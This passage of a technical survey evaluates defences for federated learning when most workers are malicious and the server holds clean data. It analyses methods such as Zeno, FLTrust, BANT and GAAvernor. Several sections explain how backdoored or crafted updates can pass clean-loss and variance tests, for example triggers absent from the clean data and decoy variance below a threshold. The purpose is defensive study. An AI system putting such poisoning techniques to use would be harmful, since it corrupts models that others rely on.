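*The clean data must represent the honest workers' task.* Zeno requires the clean loss to equal the true loss on average, FLTrust requires all data to come from one distribution, and Zeno++ and BANT include the mismatch in their error bounds. Suppose the best model for the honest workers is $x = 0$ but the best model for the clean data is $x = 0.5$. An update that moves the model from 0 to 0.5 passes every loss test, while an honest update that moves it back fails. The attackers can then hold the model at 0.5 by sending only updates that pass the server's tests.

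An unrepresentative clean dataset can also lead the server to discount honest workers' updates. If a hospital treats kinds of patients who don't appear in the clean data, its updates may barely reduce the loss on that data, and the server will give them little or no weight.

Building the server's dataset from a sample of every worker's data would defeat the purpose of federated learning, which is to avoid collecting that data. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods on these grounds. In their own test on heart recordings from five hospitals, the server used 100 recordings from a public collection instead. *Zeno++* suggests using data from a trusted third party, or from a group of trusted workers who add noise to protect privacy.

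*Attackers must not know the test examples.* A large neural network can fit 100 examples perfectly and still be wrong about everything else, so attackers who know the examples can send updates that improve the model on those and damage it elsewhere. Zeno's server draws its examples only after the updates have arrived, which is sensible if it has a large pool. FLTrust and BANT use the same small set in every round, so a single leak compromises the rest of the training run. If the server takes its examples from a public collection, attackers can get the collection too, although they may not know which recordings the server picked.

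*The harm must show in the measured loss.* The server can't detect errors on inputs that its clean data don't include. Suppose an attack affects a kind of input that makes up 1% of the task. A sample of 100 clean examples has a 37% chance of containing no such input, and a batch of four has a 96% chance. Zeno draws a new batch each round, so it will sometimes catch the attack, but a fixed dataset that lacks these inputs will lack them in every round.

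### Backdoors

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. Only the attacker knows what the trigger is, so the clean dataset doesn't contain it, and the clean loss looks the same with or without the backdoor.

We can show how this gets past a loss test by adding a second parameter $y$ to the earlier example that affects only inputs with the trigger. The clean loss is still $x^2/2$. Honest workers send the update $(2, 0)$, which Zeno scores at 0.378. Attackers send $(4, 25)$. The first component lowers the clean loss by 0.72, and the penalty for the whole update is about 0.32, so the score is 0.40. The server ranks the attackers above the honest workers and moves $y$ by 2.5 in a single round. The penalty on length lowers the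 attackers' score, but they can offset it by reducing the clean loss further through $x$.

BANT has no such penalty, so an update that combines an honest gradient with a backdoor gets the same weight as the honest gradient alone, as long as the backdoor leaves the trial loss unchanged.

FLTrust gives backdoored updates less weight because the backdoor turns them away from the direction of the server's update, $u_0$. Suppose three honest workers send $u_0$, and seven attackers send $u_0$ plus a backdoor component of equal length, perpendicular to it. Each attacker's update has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $u_0$, so together the attackers hold 62% of the weight. The combined update has a component along $u_0$ that is 0.82 times the length of $u_0$, and a component in the backdoor direction that is 0.44 times that length. Ordinary training therefore continues slightly more slowly while the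 backdoor grows.

A distance filter limits the backdoor component to $\tau$ in each round, but these components can add up over many rounds. Honest workers' updates may counteract the backdoor if their data also include inputs that resemble the trigger, but in most tasks there is no reason to expect this.

These calculations show that a backdoor can pass, but it may not in practice. *FLTrust* reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which the attackers trained on images with a trigger, then multiplied their updates by the number of workers. The backdoor almost never worked, even with 95% of the workers malicious. FLTrust resets every update to the same length, so the multiplication made no difference, and the experiment in effect tested an ordinary backdoor from a large majority. However, the attackers didn't adjust their updates to get high trust scores. The experiments' only attacks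 tailored to FLTrust aimed to raise the model's overall error, which clean data can reveal.

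## Experiments on clean-data tests when attackers are the majority

Several groups have trained models with more malicious workers than honest ones and a clean dataset on the server. When each group tested its own method, the model mostly stayed near its normal accuracy with attackers making up 50% to 80% of workers. But nearly all of these attacks raise the loss on ordinary inputs, which the server can detect using clean data.

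### Results with 50% to 70% attackers

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published an early result with Zeno. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 8 or 12 of them faulty, and the server drew four clean examples in each round. The faulty workers either trained on wrong labels, swapping class $k$ for class $9-k$, or all sent the same reversed gradient. With 12 faulty workers, the server averaged the four best-scoring updates. Under reversed gradients, training then collapsed with the average, the median and Krum, but not with Zeno, though it was slower than without faults. The paper reports the results as curves averaged over ten runs, with no table of accuracies.

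With eight faulty workers, even the plain average did well. If 12 workers send $g$ and eight send $-g$, the average is $0.2g$, which still points the right way. With 12 faulty workers, the average is $-0.2g$, and the model moves in the wrong direction. Zeno's settings were varied only with eight faulty workers, so these tests don't show how much harm a wrong setting does when most workers are faulty.

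Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian’s GAAvernor*, let a small neural network decide how much credit each worker gets. In each round the network receives the updates, the model's parameters, the clean loss $\hat L$ and the previous credits. It outputs new credits $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and the server takes the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\sum_i w_i u_i .$$

The reward is the drop in the clean loss, $\hat L(x_t) - \hat L(x_{t+1})$. After every five rounds the server adjusts the network to increase the total reward, with each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. If worker $i$'s credit rises slightly, the clean loss changes at the rate

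$$-\gamma\,\langle \nabla \hat L(x_{t+1}),\, u_i\rangle ,$$

so the adjustment favours workers whose updates lower the clean loss. BANT scores each update separately, whereas GAAvernor judges the combined step and can learn from several rounds at once.

In one test by Pan and colleagues, each of ten workers held 20,000 restaurant reviews from a different US state, and the model had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The server used fewer than ten reviews from Southern California, which none of the workers' data covered. With half of the workers malicious, accuracy was over 80%, compared with 84.5% without attackers, while robust rules designed for honest majorities did no better than guessing. The researchers report similar results with 70% attackers and on three other datasets.

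The credits also identified attackers. On handwritten digits with 35 attackers among 50 workers, 99.9% of the 35 workers with the lowest credit were attackers. A comparison method repeatedly removed the worker furthest from all the others, and only 57.1% of the first 35 it removed were attackers. That is 20 out of 35, so the workers removed included all 15 honest ones.

In one test, 70% of the workers behaved well for 1,000 rounds and then turned malicious together. The accuracy curves showed no dip, so the attackers gained little by behaving well first. A reputation based on past conduct would have protected them for a while, but the reward here depends on how the latest updates change the loss on clean data.

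The main attack in these experiments was crude. Every attacker sent almost the same vector, with 0.5 in each entry. The CIFAR-10 network has 11.2 million parameters, so that vector has a length of about 1,670, no matter how short the honest gradients are.

Molodtsov and colleagues report the most detailed results. They tested BANT and AutoBANT on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, 5,000 images per worker and 500 clean images. They also tested SimBANT, which gives a worker more weight when its model's predictions on the clean images match the true labels. With half of the workers sending random vectors, BANT reached 84.6% accuracy, AutoBANT 89.8% and SimBANT 86.5%. With 60% sending reversed gradients, BANT reached 84.6%, AutoBANT 78.3% and SimBANT 82.7%. Plain averaging reached 10% in both cases, the same as random guessing.

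In the hardest test on these images, 70% of the workers were attackers, and each sent the honest workers' average gradient, $g$, multiplied by −0.5. BANT's accuracy fell to 72.5%, AutoBANT's to 66.6% and SimBANT's to 62.3%. When only half of the workers sent $-0.5g$, BANT reached 75.1%, below the 83.2% reached by plain averaging with no defence. At that share of attackers, the plain average is $0.25g$, which still points in the same direction as $g$. The attack reverses the average only when more than two thirds of the workers are attackers.

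Random labels were also a weak test when half of the workers trained on them. Even a rule that assumes an honest majority, centered clipping with a step that mixes neighbouring updates, reached 88.7%, compared with 86.1% for BANT.

The paper reports these CIFAR-10 figures without error bars, and at least one of them conflicts with another of its results. When 40% of workers hide their changes within the honest workers' normal spread, AutoBANT reaches 88.2% in the main comparison but 71.5% in a separate experiment with the same attack and apparently the same settings. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little.

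### Results with 80% and 90% attackers

The main evidence for the case where 80% of participants are malicious is the heart-recording test by Molodtsov and colleagues. The task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each of the five hospitals held between 10,000 and 20,000 recordings, and the server held 100 public ones. Four hospitals were malicious and sent the honest gradient multiplied by −0.5.

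When BANT was under attack, the geometric mean of its detection rates for sick and healthy recordings fell only slightly, from 0.953 to 0.946. BANT's F1 score, which also reflects how many of the model's alarms are correct, fell much further, from 0.830 to 0.676.

The two scores differ because the condition is rare. The reported rates imply that about 6.5% of the recordings show it. With three malicious hospitals using the same attack, BANT's false-alarm rate rose from 2.2% to 5.3%. In 1,000 recordings, that means about 50 false alarms instead of 21, while the model still finds about 60 of the 65 real cases.

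In the same experiment, Zeno's performance depended heavily on $b$, the number of updates it discards. With four attackers among five workers, its F1 score was 0.715 at $b = 4$, 0.730 at $b = 3$ and 0.066 at $b = 2$. If the honest update $g$ ranks first, a server with $b = 3$ averages $g$ and $-0.5g$, which gives $0.25g$. With $b = 2$ it also includes a second attacker's update, so the three updates sum to zero and the model stops learning. Setting $b$ too high can also lower the F1 score. When three hospitals trained on wrong labels, the score was 0.753 at $b = 3$ but 0.619 at $b = 4$.

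Evidence with 90% attackers is thinner. Pan and colleagues mention good results in some cases, and they describe one demonstration with ten workers and handwritten digits. It began with nine attackers and one honest worker, and every worker switched sides after each 1,000 rounds. During the first 1,000 rounds, the network gave the only honest worker low credit. Its credit later followed the switches, but by then there had repeatedly been periods with only one attacker, so the demonstration is weak evidence for how the method would perform with 90% attackers throughout.

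*FLTrust* reports that on six datasets its models were as good as models trained by averaging without attackers, even when a large fraction of workers used attacks designed against it. Others who tried to reproduce this robustness got worse results.

### Why the results do not give a ranking

The table collects the results that have numbers. The last column gives the plain average without attackers as a common reference.

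| Attackers | Data | Attack | Method | Score | Average, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Reviews, 10 workers, under 10 clean | Same vector from everyone | GAAvernor | over 80% | 84.5% |
| 50% | CIFAR-10, 10 workers, 500 clean | Random vectors | BANT | 84.6% | 90.2% |
| 50% | CIFAR-10, as above | Random vectors | AutoBANT | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 60% | CIFAR-10, as above | Reversed gradients | BANT | 84.6% | 90.2% |
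| 60% | CIFAR-10, 10 workers | Reversed gradients | FLTrust (rerun) | 10.0% | 90.2% |
| 70% | CIFAR-10, 500 clean | Honest average × −0.5 | BANT | 72.5% | 90.2% |
| 80% | Heart recordings, 5 workers, 100 clean | Honest average × −0.5 | BANT | F1 0.676 | F1 0.811 |
| 80% | Heart recordings, as above | Honest average × −0.5 | SimBANT | F1 0.783 | F1 0.811 |
| 80% | Heart recordings, 5 workers | Honest average × −0.5 | Zeno, $b = 4$ | F1 0.715 | F1 0.811 |

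GAAvernor and BANT were tested against different attacks on different data, so their rows can't be compared. The 80% rows also use a different task and score from the 70% row, so they aren't a harder version of it. Even within the CIFAR-10 rows, a 60% share of attackers sending $-g$ pulls the average back more than a 70% share sending $-0.5g$.

The main comparisons by Molodtsov and colleagues also put Zeno at a disadvantage. Zeno requires the server to discard at least as many updates as there are attackers, but in most of the attacks their server discarded fewer, dropping three of ten updates on CIFAR-10 and two of five on the heart recordings. When the server discarded three updates on the heart recordings ($b = 3$), Zeno came close to BANT under all the attacks in that comparison.

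FLTrust's failure in the BANT paper is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to a reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust's weights don't depend on how many workers are honest. If the honest updates point roughly the same way as the server's, reversed ones get a weight of zero at any attacker share. FLTrust also worked in one of the paper's own tests, where 60% of the hospitals trained on wrong labels. Its F1 score was 0.753, close to BANT's 0.777.

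So the 10.0% must have some other cause. The server's reference update may have been too noisy, especially as FLTrust reached only 76.7% on CIFAR-10 without attackers. The rerun also used a full pass of local training with Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps, and this setup may not suit FLTrust. The cause is hard to determine because the published list of method-specific settings has no entry for FLTrust.

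Some of the figures for the failed methods are also inconsistent. The paper reports that under the 80% attack, FLTrust found 22% of the sick recordings and correctly cleared 1.6% of the healthy ones. With 6.5% of recordings showing the condition, these rates give an F1 score of about 0.03, but the paper reports 0.124. The failures may be real, but I would not use these numbers to estimate how badly FLTrust does.

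### What the server could achieve alone

A server with clean data could ignore the workers and train on that data alone. A defence is useful only if it does better than this, so server-only training is the natural baseline, but the main comparisons for Zeno, GAAvernor and BANT do not include it.

The omission hardly matters for GAAvernor on the reviews, because accuracy stayed close to normal even when the clean dataset was a single review, and nobody can train a useful classifier on one review. A model trained only on BANT's 500 images, about 50 per class, would probably also fall well short of 85%. The omission matters more for Zeno, because its server draws fresh examples from the same distribution as the workers' data. In the test where each worker had separate data, the server had access to all of that data, so it could have trained a good model by itself, and the workers mainly made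 training faster.

The baseline matters most for the method in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which pulls every update towards the server's own. It was tested on CIFAR-10 with 40 workers, 60% of them attackers, and ten workers took part in each round. The attackers scaled their gradients by random numbers, reversed them or trained on wrong labels. The model kept improving under all three attacks, but the paper shows the results only as curves and gives no table of accuracies.

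The server replaces each update $u_i$ with a mixture of that update and its own update $u_0$,

$$v_i = h_i u_0 + (1-h_i)\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i, \qquad h_i = c\,(1-\cos_i),$$

where $\cos_i$ is the cosine of the angle between $u_i$ and $u_0$. The experiments used $c = 0.5$. With that value, the component of $v_i$ along $u_0$ is $(1+\cos_i^2)/2$ times the length of $u_0$. It is never less than half, whatever the worker sends, and an update exactly opposite to $u_0$ turns into $u_0$ itself.

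This makes the method very hard to stop, but it may also leave the honest workers with little influence. Suppose that all honest workers send the same $g$, at a cosine of 0.2 to $u_0$, and have the same length as $u_0$. The server turns each honest update into $0.4u_0 + 0.6g$ and each reversed one into $0.6u_0 - 0.4g$. With 60% attackers the average is

$$0.4\,(0.4u_0+0.6g) + 0.6\,(0.6u_0-0.4g) = 0.52\,u_0 .$$

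The workers' gradients cancel completely, so the model learns only from the server's data. Its accuracy would still improve, which would look like successful resistance to a malicious majority.

Xiao and colleagues also tested large clean datasets on the server, with 2,000 to 6,000 images, while the 40 workers shared 50,000 training images, an average of 1,250 each. On equal hardware, the server's extra computation took 1.39 to 1.53 times as long as a worker's local training. With that much clean data, we need a curve for training on the server's data alone to know what the workers add.

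They also compared their method with FLTrust and report leads of 9.8 and 13.4 percentage points in two tests with 30% attackers. But the formula they print for FLTrust keeps the length of each worker's update and replaces its direction with the server's, whereas FLTrust keeps the direction and replaces the length. This may be a misprint, but if they ran it that way, they compared their method with something other than FLTrust.

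GAAvernor and BANT need less work on the server. GAAvernor added about 11% to the running time on CIFAR-10, but 66% on the much smaller review model. Without attackers, BANT increased the time per round on CIFAR-10 from 17.8 to 29.3 seconds.

### Unrepresentative clean data and uneven workers

In the hospital and review tests, the clean data came from a different source than the workers' data. In a third test by Pan and colleagues, 50 workers held health records from different states, and the server's examples came from Alaska. The mismatch was mild in these cases, since people presumably write about restaurants similarly across states.

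Removing whole classes is a stronger test. Pan and colleagues left five of the ten disease classes out of the clean data and had the attackers target those five. Accuracy was about 75%, slightly above the 73.1% that the average reached without attackers. If the classes were equally common, a model that got all five missing ones wrong could reach at most 50%, so the attack failed. One likely reason is that honest updates also lower the loss on the classes still in the clean data, so honest workers keep some credit and the model still learns the missing classes from their data.

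Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed three classes from the server's dataset, and also when they corrupted up to 10% of it. This fits their method, which mixes the server's direction, including any errors, into every update. They give 30% attackers as the default for these tests, so it is unclear how much worse the problem would be with a majority.

Molodtsov and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly, so that some workers had far more of certain classes than others. BANT's accuracy then swung up and down, while AutoBANT and SimBANT peaked at 85% to 88% during training under attacks that included 70% malicious workers. These peaks can't be compared with the final accuracies of 66.6% and 62.3% with evenly divided data. An operator would need another clean dataset to find the peak and decide when to stop training.

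AutoBANT needed more clean data than BANT and SimBANT. It broke down with 100 clean images and was unstable up to about 200, while the other two trained steadily with 100. AutoBANT chooses all the weights to fit the clean images as well as possible, so with few images it also fits their random peculiarities.

All these models are small by current standards. The largest in the GAAvernor tests has 11.2 million parameters, and BANT's image experiments used the same type of network. The 72-billion-parameter language model that open participants trained is over 6,000 times larger. GAAvernor would be especially hard to scale because its network takes all the updates as input, and twenty updates for that language model would contain 1.4 trillion numbers.

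### Attackers who know about the test

The attacks tested against BANT include two designed to get past older defences, and the attackers could see the honest workers' updates. Xiao and colleagues also tested attacks that keep malicious updates from standing out by their distance from other updates, but only with 30% attackers. These attacks exploit comparisons between workers, which a clean-data test doesn't rely on.

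Pan and colleagues designed attacks against the clean-data test. In one experiment, the attackers knew the pool of 1,000 examples from which the server drew its clean data, but not which examples it had drawn. They designed their updates to lower the loss on the pool and raise it on ordinary training data. When the attackers also tried to mislead the credit system, accuracy was about 82% on the reviews and 65% on the health records. Accuracy on the health records was eight points below the 73.1% reached without attackers, though Pan and colleagues call both results close to normal.

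This attack also gave its harmful aim ten times the weight of its other aim. When the pool resembles the training data, both aims involve nearly the same gradient $g$, so the result is roughly $g - 10g = -9g$. A loss test easily catches such a large reversed gradient. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about attackers who try harder to pass the test.

The theory doesn't fill this gap either. For convex losses, GAAvernor's theorem guarantees convergence to the best possible model whenever the clean examples come from the right distribution and at least one worker is honest. The bound has no penalty for too few clean examples, so as stated it would hold with just one. But Pan and colleagues concede that attackers who know the exact clean examples could gain the network's full trust. They consider such a leak unlikely because the server chooses the examples at random. That is a reasonable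 security argument, but the possibility of such an attack means the theorem can't hold against every attacker.

They also list attacks on chosen inputs, such as backdoors, as an unsolved problem. These attacks leave overall accuracy intact. The experiments with Zeno, BANT and the 2026 method measured overall performance and included no backdoors.

If the server has suitable clean data and sensible settings, a malicious majority sending reversed, random or mislabeled updates often fails to ruin the model. But these experiments don't support any guarantee against an attacker who designs updates around what the clean data leave out.

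## Combining a small clean dataset with mostly corrupted updates

How much mostly malicious workers can add to a server that could train on its own clean data depends on the size of the model. Suppose a single clean example gives a gradient with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The average over $N$ clean examples, $u_0$, then misses the true gradient by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}},$$

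where $d$ is the number of parameters, because the errors in all $d$ directions add up. With 50 clean examples and $\sigma = 1$, the error is 0.63 for 20 parameters and 1.41 for 100.

The honest workers together have much more data than the server. If 100 of 500 workers are honest and each has 100 examples, the average of their updates differs from the true gradient by only 0.1 when $d = 100$. But the server has no record of which 100 are honest. The tests in the previous two sections try to identify them by comparing whole updates with the clean data. Another approach uses the clean data only in the few directions where the workers' updates differ greatly, and uses the workers' updates in all other directions.

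### Semi-verified estimation

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) defined the general problem, called *semi-verified estimation*. A fraction $\alpha$ of a large dataset comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything. A few additional verified points are known to come from that distribution. The question is whether the large dataset reduces the number of verified points needed. In federated learning, each worker's update is one point of the large dataset, and the server wants the mean of the honest distribution.

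Charikar and colleagues solve this in two stages. They first use the untrusted data to compute a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is good, and then choose from the list using the verified points. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points, regardless of the number of parameters.

The problem is also an extreme case of the unequal beliefs discussed earlier. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) treats it as a dataset where a few points have no chance of being corrupt and all the others have a chance close to 1. The few clean points are enough for estimation despite the corrupt majority.

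### Using clean data only where workers disagree

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method that does not use the list of candidates. Zhao and Wan published an earlier version under the same title in 2023.

The method uses a simple connection between bias and variance. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the updates is honest, and in some direction their average lies a distance $\delta$ from the average of all updates. The gap between honest and malicious updates then creates a variance of at least

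$$\frac{\alpha\,\delta^2}{1-\alpha}$$

in that direction. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a variance of $V$ means that $\delta$ is at most $2\sqrt V$. So in directions where the updates vary little, attackers can't have moved the average far. Only where the updates vary a lot does the server need its own data.

The server chooses a number of directions $p$ and a variance threshold $\lambda$, and proceeds as follows.

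1. It computes the average $\bar u$ of the updates and finds the perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which they vary most, with variances $V_1 \ge V_2 \ge \dots$ (the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix).
2. If $V_p \ge \lambda$, too many directions have a large variance. The server gives each update the score
$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\langle v_j,\,u_i-\bar u\rangle^2}{V_j},$$
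removes it with probability $s_i/s_{\max}$, and goes back to step 1.
3. Once $V_p < \lambda$, it combines the two sources:
$$F = P u_0 + (I-P)\,\bar u,$$
where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the top $p$ directions.

In a two-dimensional example with $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, the true gradient is $(2, 1)$, and the server estimates it as $(2.6, 1.9)$ from its clean data. Three honest workers send updates close to $(2, 1)$. Five attackers send $(5, 1)$, and two other attackers send $(4, 40)$.

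At first the updates vary most in the vertical direction, where the two extreme attackers score about 4 and the others about 0.25. Liu and colleagues note that in practice the server can simply remove the updates with the highest scores, which here removes the two attackers. The remaining eight updates lie on a horizontal line with a variance of 2.1, which is below the threshold, so the filter stops. Their average is $(3.9, 1)$, which is wrong horizontally but right vertically. The server takes the horizontal value from its clean data and the vertical value from the workers, and gets $(2.6, 1)$. This is 0.6 from the truth, compared with 1.1 for the clean data alone and 1.9 for the workers' average.

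With a threshold of 2, the filter would have continued and done harm. The three honest workers now score 1.67 and the five attackers 0.60, because the smaller group is further from the average. The scores don't show which group is honest, so the filter has to stop while both remain, so that the clean data can be used to choose between them.

The proof requires $p > 8/\alpha$ to ensure that the filter stops in time. The average score of all updates is always $p$. If $p$ and $\lambda$ are large enough, the well-behaved honest updates have an average score of at most $p/2$, so the filter removes them at no more than half the overall rate. Their share of the remaining updates then never falls below $\alpha/2$.

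### Upper and lower bounds

Liu and colleagues analyse two kinds of attack. Under *additive contamination*, chance determines which workers are malicious, so the honest updates that remain are typical. Under *strong contamination*, the attackers see all the honest updates before choosing which to replace. For example, if they leave only the highest fifth of normally distributed honest values, the average of those values is 1.4 standard deviations too high. Real attacks probably fall between the two, because attackers rarely get to pick their workers this precisely but don't pick them at random either.

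If each worker has $k$ examples and $g$ is the true gradient, the same bound covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert F-g\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{3\sigma^2 p}{N} + \frac{15\lambda}{2\alpha} + r_n .$$

The first term is the noise of the clean data, which now enters in only $p$ directions instead of $d$. The second is the bias that attackers can hide in directions with a variance below $\lambda$. The remainder $r_n$ vanishes quickly as the number of workers $n$ grows. The two cases differ in how high the threshold has to be:

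$$\lambda > \frac{32\sigma^2}{k}\Big(1+\frac{2d}{\alpha n}\Big) \quad\text{(additive)},\qquad \lambda > \frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha k}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{16\,d\ln^2 n}{3\alpha n}}\Big)^2 \quad\text{(strong)}.$$

The factor $\sigma^2/k$ is the variance of an honest update. The brackets allow for chance, since a few honest updates in many dimensions can vary a lot in some direction even without an attack. With enough workers, the brackets are close to 1. If $p$ is also proportional to $1/\alpha$, the error is, apart from constants,

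$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big) \quad\text{(additive)},\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha k}}\Big) \quad\text{(strong)}.$$

The number of parameters no longer appears. The server needs enough clean data to decide between about $1/\alpha$ camps, however large the model is.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues attribute an error of $\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha}\big(\sqrt{d/N}+\sqrt{d/k}\big)$ to Zeno, which ranks updates by how much they lower the loss on the clean data. The table gives these rates for 50 clean examples, 100 examples per worker, noise $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

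| Parameters $d$ | Server alone | New method, additive | New method, strong | Bound attributed to Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 5.4 |

Even on these figures, the server does better without the workers if the model has fewer than about 15 parameters under additive contamination, or fewer than about 33 under strong contamination.

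None of these errors were measured. The figures for the server alone are typical errors, but the other three columns are bounds that leave out large constants. For 500 workers and 100 parameters, the smallest permitted values are about $p = 40$ and $\lambda = 0.96$. The first two terms of the bound then add up to 38.4, so even if the remainder is ignored, the guaranteed error is 6.2 instead of 0.54, which is worse than the 1.41 the server gets alone. With unlimited workers, the guaranteed error would fall to 3.8, which is better than the server's own error only for models with more than 720 parameters.

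The figure of 5.4 for Zeno's error is also uncertain. Zhao and Wan gave the error as $\sqrt{d/N}$, which is 1.41 for 100 parameters. If 5.4 were realistic, Zeno would be much worse than ignoring the workers.

In the other direction, Liu and colleagues prove that attackers can force a certain error on any method. Under additive contamination, it is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2\alpha}}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big)$$

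with a probability of nearly one half, and under strong contamination $\sqrt k$ again becomes $\sqrt{\alpha k}$. For 100 parameters, this gives 0.19 and 0.29. The theorem has to exclude large clean datasets, since a server with enough data of its own can do well without any workers. In this example it covers up to 200 clean examples.

Liu and colleagues call their method optimal because the upper and lower bounds have the same form. It is optimal in the worst case over all distributions with limited variance, and the proven bounds of 6.2 and 0.19 still differ by a factor of about 32. Better results are possible when the honest data are known to be normally distributed. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) show that any desired accuracy is then achievable with a number of trusted points that doesn't depend on $d$, but this requires an enormous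 amount of untrusted data. For noise 1, $\alpha = 0.2$ and an error of 0.5, setting all unstated constants to 1 gives about 41 trusted points and a number of untrusted points with over 13,000 digits. Chen and colleagues also cite the best achievable rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

### Experiments with 80% attackers

Liu and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 500 workers, of whom either 100 or 400 were malicious. Each worker held 100 examples, and the server held 50 clean ones. The attackers either sent random vectors or reversed their gradients. The study compared the method with Zeno and a distance filter, which were both given the true number of attackers, and with a server that trained only on its clean data. Most of the studies in the previous section left out this last baseline.

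With 400 attackers and 20 parameters, the new method did about as well as Zeno and the distance filter. It began to outperform them at 50 parameters, and the gap was larger at 100. With only 100 attackers, it did about as well as the other methods or better. In the 2023 version, with 350 attackers, the older methods no longer converged properly at 100 parameters or more, while the new one still worked at 200.

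This agrees with the claim that the method helps most when the model has many parameters. But the bounds predict little about actual performance, since the results at 20 parameters are close even though the table gives bounds of 2.4 for Zeno and 0.54 for the new method.

In 100 dimensions, the server can't solve the problem alone, because its 50 examples can't determine 100 unknowns. That makes the server alone an easy baseline to beat, but this is also the situation in which a server needs its workers.

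In the test on handwritten digits, 500 workers trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and the server had 50 clean images, about five per digit. The new method generally did best, by a clear margin with 400 attackers but only slightly with 100. The paper plots the loss but doesn't give accuracies.

Both attacks are easy cases for the method. When 400 attackers reverse their gradients, the updates cluster at $g$ and $-g$, so they differ in only one direction. In every other direction, the workers' average is close to the correct value of zero. The updates therefore identify the line on which the true gradient lies, and the clean data only have to determine the position on it. When the 400 attackers send random vectors instead, these mostly cancel out, so even a plain average, which the experiments don't include, would point roughly the right way, at a fifth of the correct length.

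A better attack would stay below the threshold. With 20% honest workers, attackers can move the average by up to $2\sqrt\lambda$ in a chosen direction, as long as they create more variance in at least $p$ other directions as decoys. In a convex problem, the honest gradients pull the model back as it moves away from the optimum, and the bounds account for the remaining error. But honest gradients do little to oppose a backdoor in the chosen direction, so it can grow from round to round, as it can under a distance filter. Neither version of the paper tests this attack.

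### How many workers the theory requires

The rate for additive contamination assumes that $n$ is at least proportional to $d/\alpha$. With 100 parameters and $\alpha = 0.2$, this means about 500 workers, the number used in the regression experiment. The digit network has 25,450 parameters, so it would need about 127,000 workers. The 72-billion-parameter language model trained with open participation would need 360 billion workers.

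With too few workers, the threshold must rise and the dependence on $d$ returns. For the digit network with 500 workers, the full error bound is about $71\sigma$, while the server alone would have an error of $22.6\sigma$. Without the constants, the bound is about $3.3\sigma$, so the method may still help a lot, as it did in the experiment, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that their analysis gives no satisfactory bound when there are many more parameters than workers.

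The condition is stricter under strong contamination, where $n/\ln^2 n$ must be at least proportional to $d/\alpha$. For 100 parameters, that means about 60,000 workers, so the 0.82 in the table doesn't apply to the experiment with 500.

The experiments also don't meet the condition on $p$. With 80% attackers, the condition requires more than 40 directions, but Liu and colleagues used five. The 20-parameter problem doesn't have 40 directions, and in the 50-parameter problem the server would have to use its own data for most of the gradient. The proof doesn't cover five directions, but five is a sensible choice in practice, because at most five groups can be as large as the honest one when $\alpha = 0.2$, and four directions are enough to separate them.

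Another condition appears only in the printed algorithm, where the server discards every update longer than $n^{1/3}$ before filtering. For 500 workers, this limit is 7.9. In the 100-parameter regression as described, the honest gradient has length about 14 if training starts from zero, so this step would discard all the honest updates. Liu and colleagues say the step mainly simplifies the analysis and may not be necessary in practice. But the theorem applies to the algorithm with this step, so it requires honest gradients to be short.

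For a whole training run, the theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. The model then approaches the optimum to within an error proportional to the error in the gradient. The failure probability in this theorem includes a term $T e^{-\alpha n/64}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, 500 workers and $\alpha = 0.2$, this term is about 210, which is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same $T$ and $\alpha$, getting the term below 1% takes about 3,700 workers.

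### Identical data and a secret clean dataset

The theory assumes that the clean examples and all honest workers' examples come from one distribution. If honest workers have different data, their updates vary a lot, and the filter can wrongly flag this variation as an attack. Suppose each honest worker holds images of a single digit. The honest updates then form ten groups, which can spread over nine directions, more than the five that the server set aside. If 20% of workers are honest, each group makes up 2% of all workers. Small groups far from the average get the highest scores, so the filter may remove honest workers first.

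Unrepresentative clean data do less damage here than when the server trains only on its own data, because they affect only $p$ directions. But the attackers largely determine those directions. For instance, if they know that the server's data come from younger patients than the workers' data, they can create disagreement in the directions where age matters.

The other assumption is that attackers know the algorithm and every honest update, but nothing about the clean dataset. Zhao and Wan show why this secrecy is necessary. Suppose the right value is 1.0 and the server estimates 1.3 from the clean data. If half of the workers are malicious and know this estimate, they can send 1.6, which is as far from 1.3 as the honest value is. The server then can't use the clean data to tell which half is honest.

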